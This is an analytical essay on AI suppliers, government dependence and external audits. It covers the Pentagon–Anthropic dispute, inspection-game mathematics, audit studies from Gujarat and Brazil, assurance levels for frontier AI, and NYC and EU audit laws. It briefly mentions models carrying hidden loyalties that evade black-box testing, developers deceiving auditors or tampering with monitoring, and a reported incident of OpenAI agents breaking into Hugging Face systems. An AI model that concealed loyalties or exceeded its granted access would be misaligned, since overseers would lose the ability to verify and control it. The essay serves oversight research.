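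Few companies can build the strongest models. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Leading a test is different from dominating sales, but large companies have an advantage in both because training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer costs little. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

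In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms on which Anthropic supplied its Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

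In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and AI surveillance, because it thought Claude too unreliable for the first and existing law too weak to govern the second. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later observed that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a supply chain risk.

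Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that he also allowed six months to phase them out. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. The delay gives some idea of how hard it is to switch suppliers. A new supplier may also need security clearance, and Anthropic's vetting for top-secret work had taken 18 months.

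The courts ruled differently on the two designations, which Hegseth had made under different laws. In August a judge in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of AI models shutting down during military operations. It also thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

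The California judge had found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon installed it in a national security system. The fear makes more sense for later versions, which the Pentagon would still have to get from the company. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

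The dispute also tests one of Forethought's safeguards. The report recommends contract terms partly because a government cannot rewrite them alone, and the Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's. But Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and he had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A supplier's refusal does little to restrain a government that can buy the same thing elsewhere. Hegseth also objected to a supplier having a veto over the Pentagon, and many people who share Anthropic's worries about surveillance might still prefer that Congress set the limits.

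### Rival suppliers, open models and the need for people

Competition among AI developers is a good protection against lock-in, because an agency with three capable suppliers can threaten to leave any of them, much as Galbraith's retail chains did with manufacturers. It also makes it less likely that one company gets far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Today's economy is a long way from that point, since no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours. But competition makes a supplier's objections easier to dismiss. The Pentagon could dismiss Anthropic's because it had other suppliers. Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several companies protects against hidden loyalties, but it also makes each company easier to replace if it refuses something.

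Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best commercial models by only a few months. If an agency runs one on its own computers, the supplier cannot withdraw it, raise the price or quietly change it, but the agency still needs chips and people who know how to run the system. The lag matters little to an office that summarises letters, though it could be decisive if AI research accelerated as Forethought expects. Open models do nothing to preserve the ability of soldiers and officials to check a ruler by refusing orders. A ruler who wants to replace them might even prefer an open model, because no company could object to how he used it.

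The best reason at present to doubt the more extreme forecasts is that governments, armies and companies still need the millions of people they employ, because AI cannot yet do everything those people do. 80,000 Hours cites a survey, now several years old, in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could perform every human task by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. Neither date deserves much confidence, because two questions that sound so similar should not have answers 69 years apart.

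Even partial automation can shift power, because a ruler doesn't have to replace everyone. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. But the people who remain may become harder to do without. If ten engineers run a benefits system that once needed a thousand caseworkers, they could stop all payments by walking out. They would have more power than any caseworker had, but ten people would also be much easier to watch, or to pay well enough that they never refuse.

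## What makes an outside audit informative

When fewer people inside an institution can refuse an order, more depends on whether people outside can find out what it is doing. An external audit is one way to find out, but the public learns something from it only if an institution with a serious fault would get a different report from one without.

### How an auditee can shape the result

Suppose an AI company wants an outside opinion on whether its new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company chooses the auditor and may prefer one known for leniency. They negotiate a contract that sets what the auditor will examine, how long it has and what it may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies usually negotiate these contracts case by case and keep them confidential. Some companies do not name the evaluators they use.

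A narrow audit contract can lead to a finding that is true but misleading. A company may run a public chatbot, a version with fewer restrictions for certain customers and a stronger model that only its own staff use. An auditor who sees only the chatbot may correctly find it safe. The company may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit, so that the finding no longer describes the system in use. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it.

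If the company can see the auditor's test questions, it can train its next model on them, and later results will look better than they should. The company usually also comments on the draft report, which lets it correct the auditor's factual mistakes and may let it fix a fault before anyone exploits it. But this also gives the company a chance to press for softer wording, so Brundage and colleagues would keep its objections on record with the auditor's replies.

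Finally, the company may black out parts of the published report. Some redactions protect real secrets, such as how the company guards its models against theft. An auditor who has read the full version can at least tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to count that against the company in their conclusions, as financial auditors already do.

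### The inspection game

Overseers cannot audit everyone all the time, so they also have to decide how often to look. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argued that overseers cannot assume a harsher penalty will make up for fewer inspections, because inspectors look less often when they expect to find nothing. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating inspectors like the weather, which does not respond to what people do. The name refers to the castaway who thought he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

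In a simple version of his model, a company gains g from a violation if nobody inspects it and loses P if somebody does. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. An inspection costs the overseer c and is worth v, which is more than c, if it finds a violation. If the overseer always inspected, the company would always comply and the inspections would waste money. If the overseer then stopped, the company would start to violate. The only stable outcome is for the overseer to inspect at random and the company to violate at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

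Let q be the chance of an inspection. The company expects to gain (1 − q)g − qP from a violation, and is indifferent when this equals zero:

q = g / (g + P)

Let p be the chance of a violation. An inspection brings in v with probability p, so the overseer breaks even when pv = c:

p = c / v

In the formula, the violation rate depends on the overseer's own costs and rewards, not on the penalty. If g is 1 and P is 4, the overseer inspects 20% of the time. If the legislature raises P to 9, the overseer inspects only 10% of the time, and the company violates as often as before. If c is 1 and v is 5, the company violates 20% of the time. If it adopts an opaque AI system that doubles the cost of an inspection, it violates 40% of the time.

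Opacity may also cause inspectors to miss things. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a parameter for inspection efficiency to the game. If an inspection catches only a share λ of violations, the overseer breaks even at p = c/(λv). A system that doubles the cost of inspection and hides half the violations would raise the violation rate from 20% to 80%.

Tsebelis applied the model to regulated industries and concluded that a government that wants fewer violations should change the regulator's payoffs. As indirect evidence, he cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that research had not firmly established that penalties deter crime. This finding fits the model, but it would also fit a real deterrent effect hidden by poor data. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that the result holds only in some cases. For example, a regulator with a fixed yearly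 budget may keep inspecting after fines go up, in which case the higher fines would deter violations.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) also analyses an overseer that announces an inspection rate and cannot go back on it. If g is 1, P is 4 and the overseer commits to inspecting 21% of the time, the company expects 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05 from a violation, so it always complies. One extra percentage point of inspection reduces violations from 20% to zero. Penalties matter again too, because with P at 9 the overseer needs to inspect only slightly more than 10% of the time.

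The commitment has to be binding because the overseer will soon find nothing wrong and want to save money by inspecting less. If the company expects that, it has no reason to comply. Whether an overseer would want to commit depends on its goals. Suppose an undetected violation does 5 units of harm, and an inspection prevents all of it. The overseer loses an average of 1 unit per round without a commitment and 0.21 with one. But if a ministry judges the overseer by how many violations it catches, an overseer that commits will have none to report. A legislature may therefore have to set the inspection rate, or leave the choice to a lottery.

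### Auditors in Gujarat

The game assumes that inspectors report what they find. The handbook chapter *Inspection games* considers companies or states that manipulate the data before an inspector sees it. An auditor may also falsify the data, particularly if the auditee is paying.

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. A certified auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures what it releases into air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules were strict, and the regulator used its powers, cutting off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before a study of the audits. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

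Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and left a random half under the old system. For the other half they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
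- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Most of these readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. When the engineers measured the same kind of plants, 59% were over the limit. That left at most 41% within it, so more than half of the plants that auditors had passed must have been over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

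The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where it had been assigned and centrally paid, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

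Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the contribution of each is unknown. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Plants can still bribe better-paid auditors if nobody checks the auditors' work, and lenient auditors still win business if plants choose who audits them, even when engineers check the work. Some auditors also kept underreporting pollution. Under the new system, 39% of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% when the engineers measured. About 30% of plants under either system submitted no audit.

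### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil avoids the problem of the paying client because its auditors work for the federal government. In 2003 the Comptroller-General's office (CGU) began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors visits each municipality for a week or two. They inspect buildings and accounts, but only for projects the head office has selected at random. If they find clear evidence of corruption in other projects, they have to ask the head office for a new order. The CGU publishes the results online and sends them to prosecutors and the police. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

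*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities on their first audit with others that the CGU had audited before. The lottery had decided which group each was in, so any difference in corruption was probably due to the earlier audit. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, 20% more likely. News of an audit also seems to have frightened mayors nearby. Where there were local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. Audits did not reduce ordinary mismanagement, such as badly kept forms and poorly stored food.

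The 8% reduction, which is small next to the result from Gujarat, leaves out part of the lottery's effect. Every municipality in the study knew that the CGU might draw it, so the figure excludes any corruption that this threat had already prevented. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that comes closer to measuring the threat's effect. In 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about a fifth. Olken also found that Indonesian villages lost less money when they were certain of an audit.

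The lottery works much like the commitment in the inspection game. No official can spare a friendly mayor, and the CGU does not stop looking at a town just because it was honest last time. But the commitment is only partly binding, because the number of lotteries depends partly on the federal budget and has varied between one and seven a year. At the average pace, a mayor's chance of being audited during one term ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro, but no mayor could work out the risk in advance.

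Avis and colleagues also used a model of how mayors decide to attribute 72% of the reduction to fear of legal consequences. In their simulations, making those consequences 10% more severe reduced corruption by 9.8%, whereas in Tsebelis's game a harsher penalty would have had no effect. The results differ because the simulations hold the chance of an audit constant. That assumption is reasonable for a lottery but doubtful for an agency that can decide each year whether inspections are still worth the money.

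### What auditors of frontier AI can see

In Gujarat, an engineer could stand where the auditor had stood and measure the same smoke. Evaluators of the most capable AI models seldom have an equivalent. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send the system questions and study its answers.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of how it works, such as its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.
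- White-box access adds the model's full internals, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does.
- Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training data, source code, internal documents and versions without safety training.

An auditor's access limits what they can conclude. If a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, an auditor with black-box access cannot easily tell whether it lacks the skill or has learned to refuse. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the refusals. Testing a version without safety training would answer the question much faster. An auditor would probably need the deeper access that Forethought recommends to look for a hidden loyalty, because the model will not reveal it in ordinary answers.

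In January 2026 most evaluators had only black-box access. Some government institutes and non-profits had seen more, including examples of chains of thought, but usually only briefly. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days, while certification in aviation takes months. Some companies updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version without notice when demand was high. They also often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions.

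These conditions would also make it hard to copy Gujarat's repeat measurements. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the tests, but evaluators often do not publish their exact questions and settings, and the model may have changed since the first test. Two honest evaluators could then get different results, and an overseer could not tell an honest difference from a false report. Companies would have to preserve the version the first evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for accountants after Enron collapsed.

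AI companies submit to outside audits voluntarily and decide how much access to give. Evaluators may lose access to the next model if they publish an embarrassing finding, so they have a reason to soften their conclusions even if they take no money from the company. In limited tests, American and British government institutes have still found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

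Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the safeguards, so each additional person with access adds risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, much as a firm considering a takeover examines the other firm's secrets in a closed room. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

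### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor relies on the company's word. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor working at the highest level could still conclude that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
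|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box access to one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; gray-box access, staff interviews and samples of logs | Carelessness; selective use of favourable results; differences between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
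| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

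In an AAL-1 report, an auditor might state that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This could be true even if more skilful testers could get the model to help, but customers may mistake it for a statement that the model is safe. Financial auditors have struggled with the same misunderstanding for decades, because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less.

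Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer no more than about a year behind the leaders, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders themselves. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would get more work if companies took this advice, though they openly acknowledge how little audits at the lower levels can show.

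One very rough estimate puts the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the higher levels at several million dollars a year. In the inspection game, an overseer that pays for its own audits and can't commit to an audit rate faces violations at a rate of c/(λv), where c is the cost of an audit, λ is the chance that it catches a violation, and v is the value to the overseer of catching one. An audit that costs twice as much therefore reduces violations only if it is more than twice as likely to catch them. If the law fixes how often audits take place, a better audit reduces violations even at a higher price. This suggests that the expensive levels are easier to justify where audits are compulsory.

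A company that wants to deceive its auditors will probably succeed at the two lower levels, where auditors rely on it to be honest about what exists. This matters more for a firm whose executives plan to misuse its systems than for one that has been careless. To catch such executives, AAL-3 includes compute accounting, in which auditors track how the company uses its chips and look for any large use it cannot explain. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and the method depends on the company not tampering with the records.

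### Who should pay the auditor

Charities and AI companies fund most evaluation of frontier AI. Enron also paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have cost Andersen both fees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on one client and to keep consulting separate from auditing. These rules and auditor rotation give auditors less reason to please a client, but some reason remains as long as the client chooses whom to hire.

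Insurers could pay instead, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But some insurers exclude harm from AI, and an insurer has little reason to look for harms that its policy doesn't cover or that victims could never trace to the company. Large customers could pay too, though they would care most about faults that affect their own business. A regulator could run a common fund, or an industry body could collect a levy from every developer. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of ten companies would cost $10 million a year, which is little for an industry that spends billions on its models.

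A levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, if the fund also chooses the auditors. Brundage and colleagues endorse none of these models because there is little evidence about them, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They would already rule out payment by the auditee for AAL-3.

A common fund would still leave auditors dependent on the company for access. An evaluator funded entirely by donations can do nothing if a developer refuses to let it in, and little if the developer allows only three days of access over a slow connection. The plants in Gujarat could not turn away the auditors the researchers sent, because a court had made the audits compulsory and the regulator backed the assignments.

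## What happened when the law required AI audits

Few governments have made AI audits compulsory. New York City requires audits of hiring software, the European Union requires audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of companies that build the most capable models. The first two laws have been in force long enough to produce results, which are mostly disappointing.

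### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores job applicants' CVs, which can let employers read only the top-scoring ones. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day.

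The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group it selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If a hiring tool picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss the bias that matters most to applicants, because men and women might score above the median equally often while men hold 45 of the top 50 places, the only ones the employer reads.

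Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though rejected applicants might sue under others. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* that some news outlets still told readers that companies now had to prove their hiring software was free of bias.

Few employers published anything. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from only five companies. A systematic search by Wright and colleagues in 2024, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use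 software to track applications. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because some of that software doesn't score applicants and some of those companies may not hire in New York.

The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register of audits. Employers posted them in different places on their websites, and some replaced each old audit with the new one, so anyone who had not saved a copy could no longer compare one year with the next.

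Wright and colleagues collected 386 published impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.8. But many audits leave out applicants who did not state their sex or race. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women above, 60 applicants left the question blank and the tool picked 10 of them. If all 60 were women, the tool picked 50 of 160 women and the ratio falls to 0.63. If all 60 were men, the tool picked men at a slightly lower rate than women. The auditor can't tell which is closer to the truth. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data and found that many of the tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule.

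*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Audit firms told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed. They also worried that the law's loose wording would let an employer choose whichever data made the tool look fairest.

### Why nobody can count the violations

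The law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a human decision. Suppose a bank's software scores every applicant, and recruiters look at the score alongside a CV and a cover letter. If the bank decides that the CV counts for slightly more than the score, it does not have to arrange an audit or give notice. Outsiders can't see how the recruiters really weigh the three, and the bank may not know either.

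An outsider who finds no audit on the bank's website therefore can't tell whether the bank doesn't use such software, uses it in a way that the law exempts, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered".

Complaints can't fill the gap, because exempt employers don't have to tell applicants about the software either. Like Britain's benefit claimants, applicants can't complain about software they don't know about, and New York made this worse by relying on complaints for most of its enforcement.

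In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

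The department had also reviewed 32 companies that researchers had identified as having published audits, and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. None of the 17 is proven, and several could come from one company. But because these companies had posted audits, they were probably among the employers trying hardest to comply. The comparison does not cover companies that posted no audit.

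The department's staff had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but they used neither. In reply to the Comptroller, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better training and more technical advice. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells these audits, expect stricter enforcement as a result. That seems optimistic, since both refusals concern employers that nobody has examined.

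The fine matters little under these conditions. An employer that left one violation uncorrected for a year could owe about $550,000. But if its chance of getting caught were one in a thousand, the expected fine would be about $550, which is probably less than an audit costs.

### Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves much less to companies' discretion. Its strictest rules, which include a yearly audit, apply to online platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and publishes the list. In August 2026 it added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the audits will cover a chatbot as well as social networks and shops.

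Under Article 37 of the Act, each service on the list must hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty, such as handling reports of illegal content, telling users about its recommendations and protecting children. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or comes with comments, the auditor recommends changes, and the company must publish a response. The report also goes to the Commission, which can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

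Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions on individual duties in the first two rounds:

| Opinion | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
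| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much harsher, because a service can meet nearly all its duties and still fail. In the second round, 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion, and only the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. Companies did worst on the narrow duty to promptly tell users who report illegal content what the service decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of reports.

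These useful findings show that accountants will report that a client broke the rules when the law is specific. An auditor can take 100 user reports and count how many got a timely reply. Duties are harder to audit when they depend on how software behaves or when nobody has defined them.

#### What the auditors tested

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three matters that depend on algorithms: whether the platforms explained their recommendations and let users change them, whether they used profiles of children to target advertising, and whether they used sensitive data, such as religion, to target it. Auditors had assessed the same duties in different ways, often without much technical depth.

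The first round of audits followed an international standard that accountants use for work other than checking financial statements. It lets auditors inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff at work, interview managers, get confirmation from third parties and repeat a procedure themselves. Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit a payroll system, where a control that works in March will probably work in June unless somebody changes it. A recommendation system gives each user different results and changes with what users watch, so a check on one day is weaker evidence of how the system will behave the next.

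TikTok tells users why it shows them a video, as the law intends. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, test accounts never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos. An auditor who checked only that each video came with an explanation could have passed the feature.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users, as those researchers did. To test the ban on profiling children for advertising, an auditor could open accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds, have half watch football videos and half watch make-up videos, and compare the advertisements each group sees. This needs no access to the company's code. The results depend on choices such as how long each account watches, so two auditors could reach different conclusions unless they agreed on a method first. Solarova and colleagues also accept that very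 rigid rules would not suit every platform.

#### Where the auditors gave no opinion

The Act's broadest duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports on this duty and found that auditors mostly checked paperwork, asking whether the company had a documented process and had matched each risk to a remedy. A company must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none said that a particular feature should have been assessed.

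Auditors have some excuse, because the law gave them no benchmark for an acceptable level of risk to an election. Many were cautious, and an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG went further, advising members that in many cases they should give no opinion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the company over it, since the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. An auditor who gave an opinion might also have to explain later why the Commission disagreed. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok got no opinion on systemic risk because of such investigations.

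FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, ignored the advice and was the only auditor to give a negative opinion on systemic risk. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation. For the second round it hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X could switch because the law caps an auditor's term at ten years but sets no minimum.

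KPMG's figures may overstate the improvement because the percentages exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If one auditor finds that a company has failed a duty and the next declines to judge it, the average improves even if the company has changed nothing. KPMG records that X got no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round. Some of the general improvement is probably real, since companies had a year to fix simple faults, but the table can't show how much. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in the system looking effective.

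The figures for individual services can also be misleading. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty within the article, so a few failures could look like many.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with its verification badges and for faults in its advertising records. It based the decision on its own findings. Its investigation of X over systemic risk, which began in 2023, was still open. Albert concludes that the audits add very little on systemic risk, where they were needed most. The third round of reports came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the reports in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* as so long and legalistic that their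 publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people use them.

### Frontier AI in the United States

American lawmakers have started to write audit rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Most of the laws they have passed so far either don't require an audit or are too new to have led to one.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Part played by outside auditors |
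|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No compulsory audit; developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, starts in January 2027 | No compulsory audit; safety and reporting duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | A compulsory independent audit every year |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Standards for auditing organisations and a state register of auditors |
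| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | A yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |
| ASSURE Act (California) | Bill, introduced on 7 December 2026 | Evaluators whom the state places inside the largest developers |

SB 53 depends on companies to report on themselves. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether the law required companies to report any of the past year's incidents to the government, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about these incidents is what companies chose to disclose. New York's law is similar and applies to developers with revenue of $500 million or more, according to GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to state AI laws.

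The compulsory audit set Illinois's bill, SB 315, apart from the California and New York laws, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. The bill also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws.

Two new California laws regulate AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a register and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a voluntary scheme that gave some legal protection to companies that submitted to testing. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system,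 and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Licensing auditors before requiring audits makes some sense, because developers suddenly required to get audits would hire whoever was available. Until the law requires audits, though, licensed auditors can only work for companies that choose to hire them.

#### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, went to House committees in July. It defines a "large" developer as one that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Both must also have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

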